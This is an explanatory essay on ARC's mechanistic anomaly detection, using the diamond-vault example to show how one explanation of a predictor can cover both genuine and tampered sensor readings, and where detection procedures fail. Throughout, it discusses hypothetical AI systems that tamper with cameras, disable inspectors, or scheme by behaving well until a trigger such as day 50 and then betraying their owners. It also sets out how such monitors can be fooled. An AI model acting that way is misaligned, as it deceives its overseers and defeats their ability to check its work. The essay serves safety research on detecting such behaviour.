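# When one explanation covers both genuine and tampered sensor readings

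## A diamond, its cameras and the usual reason for a good reading

Sensor tampering means making sensors show a good outcome that has not happened. A burglar can alter the sensors, such as by feeding old footage into a security camera, or stage what they record, such as by leaving a convincing fake in the display case. This matters in AI safety because people may come to rely on AI systems for plans too complicated to follow, and may judge those plans by what cameras and other instruments will show afterwards. A plan that tampers with the instruments then scores as well as a plan that works.

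In one proposed defence, an overseer collects situations in which good readings can be trusted, works out why an AI model predicts good readings there, and then checks whether the model predicts each new good reading for the same reason. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation, calls the general method mechanistic anomaly detection, which means flagging outputs that a model produces by mechanisms other than those behind its behaviour on trusted data. A mechanism is one way in which the model's computation produces an output, though there is no agreed formal definition. The method can fail if the explanation is loose enough to cover tampering too, or so tight that it excludes harmless new cases.

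### The vault

The standard case comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for ARC. An owner keeps a diamond in a building full of sensors and actuators, which together could stop even a very sophisticated robbery. The owner can watch the room on camera but doesn't know how to work the actuators, so has an AI system operate them.

The core of the system is a predictor, a model that takes a situation and a proposed series of actions and predicts what the sensors will show. People look at the predicted footage and judge whether it looks good. A second model learns to predict their judgements. A search procedure then compares many possible plans and picks the one whose predicted footage scores best.

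A person can follow some of these plans from start to finish, but not most of them. Among the plans nobody can follow, some trap the robber, some replace the diamond with a fake, and some tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond. The owner wants a plan that keeps the diamond, but the search scores plans by how the footage looks, so it can't prefer that plan to one that loses the diamond and produces the same footage. The search can therefore choose a plan that loses the diamond even if nothing in the system is hostile.

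More cameras help up to a point. Christiano and colleagues favour having many independent sensors, perhaps watching one another, but they don't want to depend on them. A clever enough plan might defeat all the sensors together, and whether such a plan exists depends on the particular vault. It is also uncomfortable for an owner to have to keep buying sensors to protect the diamond from their own security system. Sending someone in to look doesn't solve the problem either, because that person's report is one more reading. In the worst case, the AI system disables the inspector and writes the report itself.

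The owner could try asking the predictor what happened to the diamond. If it correctly predicts what a tampered camera will show at the end of a long and intricate plan, something in its computation must reflect the tampering. The 2021 report is named after the problem of getting a model to report this kind of information, usually shortened to ELK. The obvious approach is to train an extra component, a reporter, on questions that people can answer with confidence, and hope that it also answers harder ones truthfully. But two different reporters would do equally well in that training. One would translate the predictor's information about the diamond into human terms, while the other would work out what a person watching the footage would believe. Their answers differ only when the footage would fool a person, and those are the cases the owner cares about.

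Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) have since proved a general version of this worry in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. No training strategy that works through feedback and depends only on an agent's behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if all the feedback is correct. The agent may instead learn to simulate whatever process evaluates its answers. The theorem doesn't rule out that such training might often produce honesty in practice, but an owner who wants a guarantee has to examine something besides the answers, most naturally the model's internal computation.

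Near the end of the 2021 report, Paul Christiano and colleagues had already listed examining the "reasons" for a model's consistency as probably the approach that excited them most, though they conceded that they had no good account of what a reason is. Over the following year, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) moved almost all of its effort to this approach. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, which Christiano wrote in 2022 about joint work with Mark Xu, describes the resulting test.

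### Why the picture of a diamond needs explaining

The test starts with a clean set of training situations. In each one, the diamond appears to stay in the vault, and the overseer trusts that it appears to stay because it actually does. One way to collect such situations is to let a weak AI operate the vault, so that people can follow everything it does. On the clean set, the predictor will often correctly predict that the cameras will show the diamond staying in the vault.

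That prediction is more peculiar than it first appears. To show a diamond at all, as ARC points out, the predictor has to make millions of pixels fit together in an intricate way. Each camera views the diamond from a different angle, yet the views agree, as they would if the cameras were all filming a single object. The diamond's position and physical characteristics also barely change over time. A network with random weights would essentially never produce output like this. When a computation keeps producing such a specific pattern, something about the computation ought to explain it.

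One explanation, which ARC calls teleological, is that training fitted the predictor to reality, where camera footage has these regularities. This is true, but it can't help detect tampering. A predictor that matches reality will also correctly predict the footage of a fake diamond, and the explanation accounts for that prediction just as well as for the prediction about a real one.

The mechanistic explanation leaves out the training history. Once training is over, the predictor's output depends only on its weights and input, so it should be possible to explain any of its behaviour from its weights and the properties of its inputs. The explanation π is a mechanistic explanation of why the predictor shows the diamond as safe on the clean set.

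The contents of π depend on the predictor. A very simple predictor might have built-in objects with stable properties, including a diamond. A more elaborate one might model physics in detail, so that the diamond's persistence on camera follows in a complicated way from light reflecting off stable patterns of atoms. Christiano and colleagues give an even simpler case. Suppose one neuron represents the diamond being in the room at ten minutes, another represents it being there at eleven minutes, and a large weight connects the two. That weight explains why the diamond tends to stay put. One could also run the whole model on many inputs and observe that the diamond tends to stay put, which they call the "just because" reason. This confirms the regularity but doesn't identify anything in the model to look for on a new input.

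### Estimating from an argument

ARC hopes to use heuristic arguments to explain why a diamond present now will probably be present a minute later, since nobody expects to prove this from the weights of a predictor as complex as a physical simulation. A heuristic argument is a reasoned estimate, short of proof, that treats quantities as independent unless someone points out a link between them. Number theorists often argue this way. Among integers of around *e* to the power of a billion, roughly one in a billion is prime, so a stretch of a trillion of them should contain about a thousand primes. We can be quite confident of that estimate, even though proving anything close to it may be out of reach.

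In *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) write G(Y | π) for the estimate of a quantity Y given an argument π. In their running example, Y is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102, …, √120. Without an argument, each digit is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, so the estimate is 20 × 4.5 = 90. A proof that the sixth digit of √101 is 5 changes the estimate to 5 + 19 × 4.5 = 90.5, and proofs for all twenty digits bring it to the true sum, 78.

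G works rather like a proof checker. It doesn't search for arguments of its own, so its estimate is only as good as the arguments it receives. If π includes a proof that Y lies between two bounds, G(Y | π) should lie between them too. G(Y | π) is useful for catching tampering because it depends on what π leaves out. It reflects only the computations in π, even when the true value of Y is already available by other means.

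No satisfactory G exists yet. Christiano and colleagues consider several formal conditions that a good estimator should meet and find problems with each. They also leave open how G should treat a cherry-picked argument, such as one that computes all the positive terms in a sum and none of the negative ones. This matters to an overseer because someone who could choose π freely might pick one that makes any reading look expected.

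### The test in two steps

Let *x* be a situation together with a proposed plan, and let *f*(*x*) be 1 if the predictor shows the diamond safe and 0 if it doesn't. Let *D* be the clean set.

1. Find an explanation π for which G(average of f over D | π) is high, in line with how often the predictor really does show the diamond safe on the clean set.
2. Take a new input *x\** for which f(x\*) = 1, and work out G(f(x\*) | π). If the estimate is high, π covers the new reading. If it is low, the predictor is showing a safe diamond for some reason that π leaves out, and the overseer treats the plan as possible tampering.

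Running the predictor has already shown that f(x\*) equals 1. The second step sets that knowledge aside and estimates f(x\*) anyway, to see whether the reasons that were good enough for the clean set would have led anyone to expect this reading.

Christiano and colleagues state the test more generally, for any model that achieves a low loss, meaning a low score on the measure of error used in its training. They imagine a financial assistant that buys stocks and moves money between accounts. On its training data, the assistant has a low loss because it makes good financial decisions. On some new input, it has a low loss because it is running a money-laundering scheme that the loss function doesn't detect. An explanation based on good financial decisions would predict a high loss on that input, and the gap between the predicted and observed loss is the signal.

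Ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs. This method looks for unusual processing by the model, so even a very strange input raises no alarm if the model processes it in the usual way. An ordinary input, such as footage of a robber who looks like any other visitor, can still raise the alarm if the model processes it in an unusual way.

This is still far from a working detector. A researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) writes in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* that nobody has managed to turn the hope into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that it is mostly set aside while ARC works on explaining why models achieve low loss. Christiano, who returned to ARC as executive director in 2026, gives much the same reason in *returning to arc*. He writes that the bottleneck will probably be finding explanations at all, and puts the chance that finding them is tractable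 for neural networks below 50%.

### A diamond swapped between two frames

In ARC's main illustration, all this machinery is in place and the predictor models physics. The explanation π for the clean set is that a diamond looks stable on camera because the camera picks up light reflected from a stable arrangement of atoms. The arrangement doesn't change from one frame to the next, so neither does the pattern of light.

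Now suppose a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video. The footage shows no change, so anyone comparing frames would conclude that the diamond had never moved. Yet π no longer applies, because it relied on the diamond's atoms staying where they were. The second frame matches the first because the robber studied how the diamond looked and made an object that reflects light in nearly the same way. Someone reasoning only from π who followed the predictor's model of the heist up to the diamond's removal would have no reason to expect a diamond in the next frame. The estimate G(f(x\*) | π) should therefore be low, and the overseer should reject the plan.

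π also fails for other methods of theft. If the robber interferes with the camera, it no longer records light from those atoms, so π fails at that point. A perfect replica, correct down to the position of each atom, is a harder case because the arrangement of atoms is the same before and after. ARC answers that π also includes a reason for the arrangement's stability, which is that the forces holding the atoms in place can withstand small disturbances. Replacing the whole diamond with a copy is an enormous disturbance, and it leaves the arrangement unchanged only because someone engineered it to.

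Christiano and colleagues had made a similar point in 2021 about a chair. If someone removes a chair at 7:05 and puts an identical one in its place, the chair looks the same at 7:06 because someone chose the replacement carefully, not because nothing has happened to it. The same is true if someone replaces the chair bit by bit over that minute. The overseer only needs to know why the chair looks the same, even if philosophers can argue about whether it is still the same chair.

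There is a more general reason to expect the usual explanation to fail when someone tampers. A camera pointed at a moving picture could show almost anything. It shows an undisturbed vault only if somebody has made the picture look like one, and the usual explanation, in which nobody has touched the diamond, doesn't include that effort. ARC suggests that it may be impossible to steal the diamond while it stays on camera for the normal reason, and that an action which left the normal reason intact could plausibly count as not stealing it. This is a conjecture drawn from a handful of imagined thefts. In each of them, the test succeeds because π goes down to the level of atoms and light. An explanation based only on each frame tending to resemble the one before it would have covered the fake as well.

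## How one explanation comes to cover both genuine and tampered readings

An overseer can rule out the crude explanation that each frame resembles the last by requiring an explanation in terms of atoms and light. This may not be enough, because an explanation can be correct about every situation in the clean set and still cover a theft. It may list tampering as an alternative, contain harmless parts that together amount to tampering, or describe the system too broadly to distinguish guarding a diamond from faking its picture.

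### An explanation with an "or" in it

A neural network probably has more than one reason for showing a safe diamond. The Alignment Research Center expects that a messy model could have many rules of thumb, perhaps a thousand, for why an image doesn't change over time. In the simplest case, N mechanisms make the diamond appear safe with probabilities p₁, p₂, …, p_N, and no two ever operate together. The chance that the diamond appears safe is then the sum of these probabilities. An explanation that omits one mechanism underestimates the total by that mechanism's probability, so the most accurate explanation includes them all.

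Tampering is likely to be on the list even if the clean set contains no example of it. The clean set is a sample, and the process that produced it may have had a small chance of producing tampering. If that process produces tampering once in a million situations, a clean set of a million has about a 37% chance of containing none. Mark Xu made a similar argument in a 2023 podcast interview with Daniel Filan, saying that a million clean samples show only that the rate of bad behaviour isn't much above one in a million. The predictor may well have learned what footage from an altered camera looks like, because it has to predict footage correctly whatever the cause.

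Suppose the diamond appears safe in 90% of situations, and tampering accounts for one situation in a million. "The diamond stayed where it was" then predicts a rate of 89.9999%, while "The diamond stayed where it was, or someone altered the cameras" predicts exactly 90%. Under a new plan that feeds old footage into the cameras, the first explanation gives no reason to expect a diamond on screen, so the overseer gets a warning. The second confidently predicts a diamond on screen, because the plan involves altering the cameras.

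The longer explanation describes the predictor correctly, because the predictor shows a diamond under either condition. In a comment on the 2022 Alignment Research Center post, Christiano reduces the situation to a circuit that outputs 1 if A is true or B is true. In the post's version for language models, a model asked whether at least one of two propositions is true may answer "yes" because it believes the first or because it believes the second. If every "yes" in the trusted examples comes from believing the first, an overseer would want an explanation that includes only the first, but a full account of how the model answers such questions includes both.

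One remedy is to remove the explanation's rare alternatives and check whether it still works on the clean set. This helps only if tampering appears in the explanation as something an overseer could remove.

### Small faults that add up to a theft

Suppose a camera sits above the diamond and a scale sits underneath it. In the clean set, both usually register a diamond because there is one, but a dip in the power supply sometimes freezes the camera on its last image, and grit sometimes jams the scale at its last weight. To account for all the readings, including those where the sensors disagree, an explanation needs three parts: a real diamond sets off both sensors, a power dip can keep the camera showing one, and grit can keep the scale showing one.

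None of these parts describes tampering. But a plan could cause a power dip, pour grit into the scale and let the robber leave with the diamond. The explanation covers the camera's reading through the power dip and the scale's reading through the grit, so it covers both readings together. Xu raised this possibility in the interview with Filan, describing tampering as manipulating the "noise" in each sensor. Filan objected that what counts as manipulating noise seems to depend on the model, and it does. If the robber plays old footage instead, and the model handles that differently from a power dip, the explanation may not cover it.

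Independence between the faults doesn't help. If each occurs once in a thousand situations, an estimator that treats them as independent will put the chance of both at about one in a million. But that is an average over the clean set, and the overseer is asking about one particular plan. That plan makes each fault certain, so the estimate is 1 × 1 = 1. Adding sensors doesn't help either. Ten independent faults at the same rate would coincide by chance once in 10³⁰ situations, so the clean set would never contain such a case, yet an explanation with ten separate faults would cover a plan that caused all ten.

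A search over plans could easily select this combination. In Xu's example, a robber is on the way and the predictor takes the positions of five levers as input. Pulling the first three builds a wall that stops the robber. The fourth turns on one sensor and the fifth turns on the other. Each lever costs a dollar to pull, so protecting the diamond costs three dollars and making both sensors report it costs two. A search based only on the readings and the price will select levers four and five.

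Xu hopes that looking at why the two sensors usually agree will keep the individual faults in the explanation and leave out their combination. This works only if "both faults at once" is a separate, removable item, which depends on how the explanation divides the network into mechanisms. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), mechanistic anomaly detection mainly needs better ways to make that division. Sparse dictionary learning, a family of methods that break a network's internal activity into separate features, can show which features are active on an input. But it doesn't identify the active mechanisms, which are in the network's parameters.

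### "The AI wanted it"

Filan then suggested a different explanation to Xu. Robbers come for the diamond, and the AI tampers with all the sensors so that the diamond still appears to be there. Both sensors report a diamond because the AI wanted them to, so the explanation doesn't require two faults to coincide. If the AI was also trying to get a diamond on camera throughout the clean set, the same explanation covers those readings, when it succeeded by keeping the real diamond safe.

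Xu answered that mechanisms "have to be more detailed than that". Wanting a diamond to appear on camera isn't enough to make it appear, so the explanation must describe the particular action that does this and how it works. To tamper with two sensors, the AI must manipulate each one. Described this way, the theft again depends on two separate manipulations that hardly ever occurred together on the clean set. If the AI builds a wall instead, the detailed explanation is that the wall keeps the robber out, so the diamond stays in place and sets off both sensors.

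Filan objected that if the AI is very good at getting what it wants, anyone who knows that it is trying to make a diamond appear can infer, with high probability, that both sensors will report one. Xu agreed that "the AI wanted X, therefore X" is, in a compelling sense, a valid argument, and said that this area was confusing. He also wondered how anyone could certify the clean set if the AI is always trying to make it look as though there is a diamond. He tentatively suggested starting from a randomly initialised AI, which is too incoherent to hack anything, and asking whether a more sophisticated one gets diamonds on camera for the same reason. He thought the problem became simpler with a predictor that only predicts. Filan pointed out that a supposed predictor might be trying to fool people, and Xu accepted that assuming a benign one is often unrealistic.

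Xu's answer is convincing for the two-sensor vault, but it needs a rule about how much detail is enough, and he didn't supply one. Every explanation leaves something unexplained. Even the one about atoms and light assumes the laws of physics. Xu also didn't show that a sufficiently detailed account of tampering will always differ from one of protection. In ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, Christiano guesses that there is about a 20% chance that distinct mechanisms can always be told apart in a sense strong enough to rule out sensor tampering.

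Ramana Kumar raised a similar point with Christiano in the comments on the 2022 Alignment Research Center post. The explanation π is about circuits in the predictor, and Kumar suggested that some of those circuits might do something like tracking a stable object on the clean set without really tracking one. π could then still hold after the diamond was gone. Christiano replied that a heuristic argument has to trace which activations are correlated and how they produce the prediction, not just assert that the predictor works. He doubted that Kumar's case was possible, but he couldn't rule it out and asked for a concrete example.

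By 2026 ARC had something closer to a rule about what an explanation may take as given. It had earlier considered allowing some facts about a computation, such as a queen in chess being worth nine pawns. In his reply to David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher who wrote *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), Christiano says this was scary because "the model tells the truth" might then also pass as a basic fact. ARC now wants to explain everything that happens inside a purely computational system, and take as given only facts about the data the system receives. By that standard, an explanation can't end with "the AI gets what it wants", because that is a fact about the AI's own computation.

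The standard helps less when the competent party is outside the model. Matolcsi explains food on shop shelves by saying that the shop has competent employees whose job is to put it there. He doesn't know where they buy it or how they transport it, and he thinks that in a world full of agents, events often can't be explained concisely any other way. Suppose the vault's AI hires people to make sure the cameras keep showing a diamond. If the predictor represents only that these people usually do what they are paid for, it contains no finer detail to find, and one explanation covers both honest guards and skilled forgers. Christiano agrees that an AI building another AI to do its job is dangerous. Neither the overseer nor the first AI will be sure that the second is aligned, and ARC doesn't promise that the second will be.

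### One aim behind loyalty and betrayal

Matolcsi sees a related problem with scheming models, which behave well during training to serve a hidden aim. A schemer that finally betrays people might do so for the same reason it behaved well, since it has always taken whatever action was most useful for gaining power in the long run. For example, a system might guard one diamond faithfully for a year because the owner will then put it in charge of ten more vaults, and let thieves in once it controls them all. "It did what would get it the most power" explains both the year of good service and the robbery.

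The Alignment Research Center (ARC) looks at what makes a scheming predictor's answers vary, since honest answers and betrayal may use the same parts of the network. On the clean set, ARC says, the answers vary because the predictor's beliefs about the world vary, while its decision to answer honestly stays the same. In the betrayal, that decision changes.

Xu gave Filan a simple example of this. An AI checks each day whether it has reached day 50, and will attack people if it has. Training stops at day 40. One explanation is that the AI behaves well before day 50 and attacks from then on. This explains its conduct in training perfectly, but also covers the attack. Another is that the check always comes out the same way, which explains the training just as well but fails on day 50. Xu wants the second explanation, though he admits that preferring such explanations could also flag an AI for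 noticing that the year is now 2024 when it has only seen earlier dates.

The day-50 case shows that a usefully narrow explanation can exist, but it is an easy case because the check really was constant. Matolcsi adds that a schemer may already have committed small, unnoticed acts of subversion during training. Its answer to "should I betray them now?" would then have varied on the supposedly clean set, and an accurate explanation would have to include that variation. Matolcsi allows that there may be a way to flag betrayal as unusual without too many false alarms, but he says he never understood why ARC believes there has to be one.

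### What a penalty on length can do

It is tempting to deal with all this by preferring shorter explanations. The clause "or someone altered the cameras" makes an explanation longer and contributes almost nothing on the clean set, so a complexity penalty, which charges an explanation for its length, might get rid of it. One could score each explanation by

error + λ × length

and choose the one with the lowest score. Here the error is the share of good readings on the clean set that the explanation fails to cover, and λ is the exchange rate between length and accuracy. Dropping a clause of length ℓ that covers a share p of the readings saves λℓ and costs p, so the clause goes if λℓ is greater than p. With a tampering clause 1,000 symbols long that covers one reading in a million, any λ above one in a billion per symbol will remove it.

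Nobody has a principled way to choose λ. If a model is planning to do something terrible on rare occasions, "it behaves normally" is a shorter account of the model than "it behaves normally, with rare exceptions", but a worse one. A small λ keeps the exceptions in the explanation, while a large one removes them along with rare mechanisms that are innocent. Suppose a backup lock saves the diamond once in a million situations, and describing it takes 1,000 symbols, as describing the tampering does. The score treats the two identically, so every value of λ that drops the tampering also drops the lock, and the overseer then gets a warning whenever the lock saves the diamond. The lengths also depend on the language of the explanation. In a language that already has terms for cameras and footage, the tampering clause might be only a few symbols long.

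A penalty on length helps less with the camera and the scale. The explanation has no clause about tampering to delete, and each fault accounts for about one reading in a thousand, which may well justify the length it adds. If the language lets faults combine freely, an explanation that rules out both faults happening together is longer, because it needs an extra clause to say so.

The penalty can make matters worse when the explanation is "the AI wanted it", because "The AI wants the cameras to show a diamond, and it gets what it wants" is much shorter than any account of locks, atoms and light. Christiano's 2026 reply in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* suggests resisting this by counting what such a sentence leaves unstated. He also prefers simpler facts, but he argues that "the model M always behaves nicely", taken as a fact about the data, is about as complicated as M itself. By comparison,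 the fact that "Obama" tends to follow "Barack" is simple, and a tiny set of the model's parameters represents it. Counted this way, "the AI gets what it wants" is complicated because "the AI" stands for an entire network. ARC hasn't yet tested the idea, and Christiano expects to do so only once ARC can explain networks in purely computational settings.

ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* lists finding "sufficiently specific explanations" among three major challenges and calls it a natural candidate for the main technical risk. Under its newer plan, ARC wants a broader explanation. For a network with a trillion parameters, Christiano now hopes for a single explanation of roughly the same size that would help answer typical questions about the network instead of accounting for one chosen behaviour. If the network has learned how altered cameras behave, the explanation should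 include that. After finding the explanation, the overseer would have to separate tampering from the other mechanisms by working out which of them a new reading depends on.

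## Checking which parts of the explanation a new input needs

One way to work this out is to delete mechanisms from the explanation and see whether the new reading still follows. Christiano turned this idea into a procedure in the appendix to the 2022 Alignment Research Center post:

1. Find an explanation π of why the predictor often shows a safe diamond on the clean set.
2. Choose a tolerance ε that is larger than the probability of tampering on the clean set.
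3. Consider the sub-explanations of π, each of which keeps some of its mechanisms and ignores the rest. Call a sub-explanation π′ "plausibly good" if it explains at least 1 − ε of the behaviour on the clean set.
4. Take a new input for which the predictor shows a safe diamond. Find the plausibly good sub-explanation that explains the least of this reading, and note how much it explains.
5. If that amount is low, flag the input as possible tampering.

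In the notation of the two-step test, the score for a new input x\* is the minimum of G(f(x\*) | π′) over all plausibly good π′.

The overseer takes the minimum because they don't know which mechanisms in π are forms of tampering, only that these mechanisms together account for less than ε of the good readings. Deleting exactly those mechanisms would therefore leave a plausibly good sub-explanation that contains only honest mechanisms. The overseer can't identify this sub-explanation, but if every plausibly good sub-explanation covers the new reading, this one does too.

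The test Christiano and colleagues described in 2024 used a single set of arguments, so one over-general argument could let a theft go unflagged. This check prevents that when an explanation contains an "or". Removing the clause "or someone altered the cameras" barely weakens the explanation on the clean set, but the shorter explanation gives no reason to expect a diamond on screen when a plan feeds old footage into the cameras. The overseer uses the shorter explanation and flags the plan.

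Christiano made the same point to Ramana Kumar in the comments on the Alignment Research Center post. He wrote that it doesn't matter if some explanations cover both the clean set and the theft, as long as another covers the clean set but not the theft. He also suggested that the overseer might compare all possible explanations, not just the parts of one π, if this didn't cause false positives. That could help with "the AI wanted it", which has no obvious parts to delete, because an explanation in terms of locks and light would cover the clean set but not the theft.

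### Five reasons for a safe-looking diamond

Suppose the diamond appears safe in every situation that the process behind the clean set produces, each time for exactly one of five reasons. The overseer sets ε at 0.001, so a plausibly good sub-explanation must account for at least 99.9% of the good readings.

| Why the diamond appears safe | Probability | What remains without it | Can the overseer drop it? |
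|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal it | 0.6 | 0.4 | No |
| The main lock holds | 0.3 | 0.7 | No |
| A guard stops the robber | 0.0991 | 0.9009 | No |
| Someone feeds old footage into the camera | 0.0005 | 0.9995 | Yes |
| A backup lock holds | 0.0004 | 0.9996 | Yes |

The guard matters in fewer than one situation in ten, but an explanation without it falls far short of 0.999. The old footage and the backup lock together account for only 0.0009, so the overseer can drop either or both. That makes four plausibly good sub-explanations: the full list, the list without the footage, the list without the backup lock, and the list without either.

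If a new plan relies on the guard, all four cover it, so the lowest score is 1 and the plan passes. If the plan relies on old footage, two of the four give no reason to expect a diamond on camera, so the lowest score is 0 and the overseer flags it. A plan that relies on the backup lock also scores 0, even though the diamond is safe. In these numbers, the lock and the footage differ only in that the lock is slightly rarer. The procedure flags tampering because it is rare on the clean set, so it also flags anything else that is equally rare.

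When the reasons are disjoint like this, the overseer doesn't need to compare whole sub-explanations. It flags a plan if the reason the plan relies on accounts for a share of ε or less of the good readings. Any ε from 0.0005 to just under 0.0991 would give the same verdicts. Outside that range, the two possible mistakes have very different consequences. With ε at 0.1, the overseer could also drop the guard, and would reject some good plans. With ε at 0.00045, it could no longer drop the old footage but could still drop the backup lock, so it would accept the theft and reject the lock.

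In situations like those in the clean set, the backup lock would cause a false positive only four times in 10,000. An overseer choosing among many plans can choose another when that happens. Christiano calls such false positives mild and "extremely manageable", but says that situations unlike the clean set cause much worse ones.

### A billion equally common reasons

Even in familiar situations, false positives stay mild only if most good readings come from reasons more common than ε. Christiano gives a case where none do. The tolerance ε is one in a billion, and a billion equally important factors make the diamond appear safe, perhaps a billion different types of object permanence (the tendency of things to stay where they are). On a new input, the diamond appears safe because of object permanence type 79,927,168.

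Deleting that type of object permanence leaves exactly 1 − ε of the behaviour explained, so the remaining explanation is plausibly good. But the remaining explanation doesn't cover the new input, so the overseer can't tell this type from tampering. The same is true of the other 999,999,999 types, so the overseer would flag every honest plan.

Christiano offers two solutions. One is to use a smaller ε. If ε is half a billionth, the overseer can't drop any of the types and all the honest plans pass. But this is safe only if tampering accounts for less than half a billionth of the good readings on the clean set.

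The other approach is to ask the AI for a distribution over plans that more closely matches the usual mix of reasons for the diamond appearing safe. Christiano doesn't elaborate, but the overseer could presumably score the whole distribution instead of one plan. Deleting any single type of object permanence from the explanation would leave nearly all the plans explained, whereas deleting tampering would leave none explained if every plan tampered with the camera. The drawback is that the AI can no longer choose the plan it rates best, because that plan might rely on a single rare reason.

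### Parts that resemble terms in a sum

The procedure also depends on what counts as a sub-explanation. Christiano says that choosing one should be like picking out terms from a sum, rather than like training a discriminator, a model that can sort individual cases into good and bad by any rule.

If the overseer could use any exception, one sub-explanation would be "π, except on this new input". The new input isn't in the clean set, so it accounts for the clean set as well as π does, and is plausibly good even if ε is zero. This sub-explanation doesn't explain the new input, so the lowest score is 0. The overseer could make the same kind of exception for any new input, so it would flag them all.

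Since the procedure takes the minimum, the problem is a plausibly good sub-explanation that fails to explain the instance. The post instead says that with such freedom one could always find a plausibly good reason that "explains any given instance". This is probably a slip, because that would be a problem if the procedure took the maximum, in which case every theft would pass.

Terms in a sum don't allow this trick, because deleting a term removes it for every input. An overseer who deletes the guard to avoid covering one new plan also loses every reading on the clean set that depended on a guard. That loss protects honest plans from being flagged.

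Allowing more sub-explanations can lead the overseer to flag more situations. Suppose K of them are plausibly good. Each one fails to cover at most a share ε of the situations that the clean-set process produces, so the overseer will flag at most K × ε of those situations. With the five reasons, K is 4 and the limit is 0.4%. The actual share is 0.09%, and more than half of that is tampering. If the overseer can make any exception they like, neither K nor the share of false positives has a limit. In his forum replies, Christiano lists bounding the number of sub-explanations among the problems that may or may not be solvable.

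Ruling out arbitrary exceptions doesn't settle how finely to divide π into mechanisms. Suppose π splits the guard's successes according to which of a hundred guards was on duty. If the guards are equally successful, each mechanism has a probability of 0.000991, just under ε. The overseer can then drop any one of them, so it will flag every plan that relies on a guard. Or suppose π combines the guards and the old footage into one mechanism, "The AI gets a diamond on camera despite the robber." This has a probability of 0.0996, which is far too high for the overseer to drop it, so the overseer does not flag the theft. The predictor, the clean set and ε are the same in all these cases, and only the division has changed. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) avoids this division in trained networks by measuring how well trusted samples account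 for an output.

### Deleting a correlation

ARC does have one worked-out example of an explanation with removable parts. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, describe cumulant propagation, a method for estimating the average output of a circuit that adds and multiplies numbers. The method passes statistics about the circuit's values from one gate to the next. For two values X and Y,

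average of XY = (average of X) × (average of Y) + Cov(X, Y)

where the covariance, Cov(X, Y), measures how far X and Y tend to rise and fall together. An argument is a list of the combinations of values to keep track of. If the pair X and Y is on the list, the estimate includes their covariance. If not, the method takes the covariance to be zero, which amounts to treating X and Y as independent. Deleting a combination from the list gives a sub-explanation.

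Items of this kind could help with the vault where a power dip freezes the camera and grit jams the scale. Xu told Filan that an overseer should be suspicious whenever deleting something worsens predictions about the training data by only about one part in a thousand but makes the prediction about the new input much worse. He suggested requiring the remaining mechanisms to explain, say, 99.9% of the variance in the model's behaviour across training situations. Assuming that the two faults never coincide barely worsens predictions on the clean set, but under a plan that causes both faults, it removes the only reason to expect both sensors to show a diamond.

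Cumulant propagation estimates averages, but the overseer also needs an estimate for one particular input. Christiano writes in the forum comments that cumulant propagation and Wick products, which separate the contributions to a product of random quantities, had given ARC a clearer idea of how to credit an effect to part of an argument. This idea is well short of a method for neural networks.

Even in small examples, deleting an item can do more damage than it should. Take three quantities X, Y and Z, each with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The covariance of X and Y is 0.9, and so is the covariance of Y and Z. If the list leaves out X and Z, cumulant propagation takes their covariance to be zero and estimates the average of (X − 2Y + Z)² as

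6 − 4 × 0.9 − 4 × 0.9 = −1.2

A square can't have a negative average. Since X and Z both follow Y closely, a better guess for the missing covariance is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which raises the estimate to 0.42. Christiano and colleagues can fix the problem for pairs with a little more computing time, but they don't know how to fix it for larger combinations without an exponential slowdown. For the overseer, a low score is supposed to mean that the new reading depends on something missing from the sub-explanation, but it could also mean that the deletion has made the estimate absurd.

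Selective deletion causes another problem when some terms are positive and others negative. Christiano and colleagues consider a sum in which every term is +1 or −1, and an estimator that estimates each term as zero until an argument computes it. Suppose 52 terms are +1 and 48 are −1. The true sum is 4, but an argument that computes only the negative terms gives an estimate of −48. When the overseer searches for the lowest score, it is looking for this kind of argument.

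The requirement to explain the clean set limits the damage, but how much depends on what "explain" means. Suppose floodlights raise the share of situations in which the camera shows the diamond by 20 percentage points, and fog lowers it by 20. Deleting both from the explanation leaves the average on the clean set unchanged, so the reduced explanation would plausibly count as good for any ε. It would also give a low score to a harmless plan that relies on the floodlights, even though floodlights are common. Xu's requirement is stricter because it refers to variance. An explanation that omits the floodlights and the fog can still get the average right, but it can't be used to predict in which situations the camera will show the diamond.

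### A trusted set and a number for tampering

The guarantee behind the minimum holds only if tampering accounts for less than ε of the behaviour on the clean set, and it is hard to see how an overseer could establish this by inspection. If someone examines *n* situations chosen at random and finds no tampering, they can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/*n*. They would therefore need to examine about 3,000 situations for an ε of 0.001, and about three billion for an ε of one in a billion. The bound also requires the examiner to be able to recognise tampering, which successful tampering prevents.

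The number therefore has to come from knowing how the data arose, for example that the AI operating the vault was too weak to fool the cameras. But a weak AI will produce a narrow set of situations. In the *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* part of *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, Matolcsi doubts that a training set can be both diverse enough to be useful and clean enough to contain no misaligned behaviour.

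Some contamination is tolerable, however. In the Alignment Research Center (ARC) comments, Vikrant Varma proposed a model that uses deceptive reasoning to produce its outputs on the clean set, perhaps because it has read ARC's post on anomaly detection, so π has to include this reasoning. Christiano replied that if the model always decides to tell the truth on the clean set, a sub-explanation can replace that decision with the constant "tell the truth" and explain the clean set just as well. As with the day-50 check, the constant fails once the model decides to lie, so the overseer flags the output.

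The same reasoning partly answers Matolcsi's worry that a schemer may already have committed small, unnoticed betrayals in training. If these make up less than ε of the behaviour, the constant is still accurate enough to count as plausibly good, and the overseer would flag a later betrayal. If they are more common, every plausibly good sub-explanation may have to include the model's decision to betray people, and a later betrayal could go unflagged.

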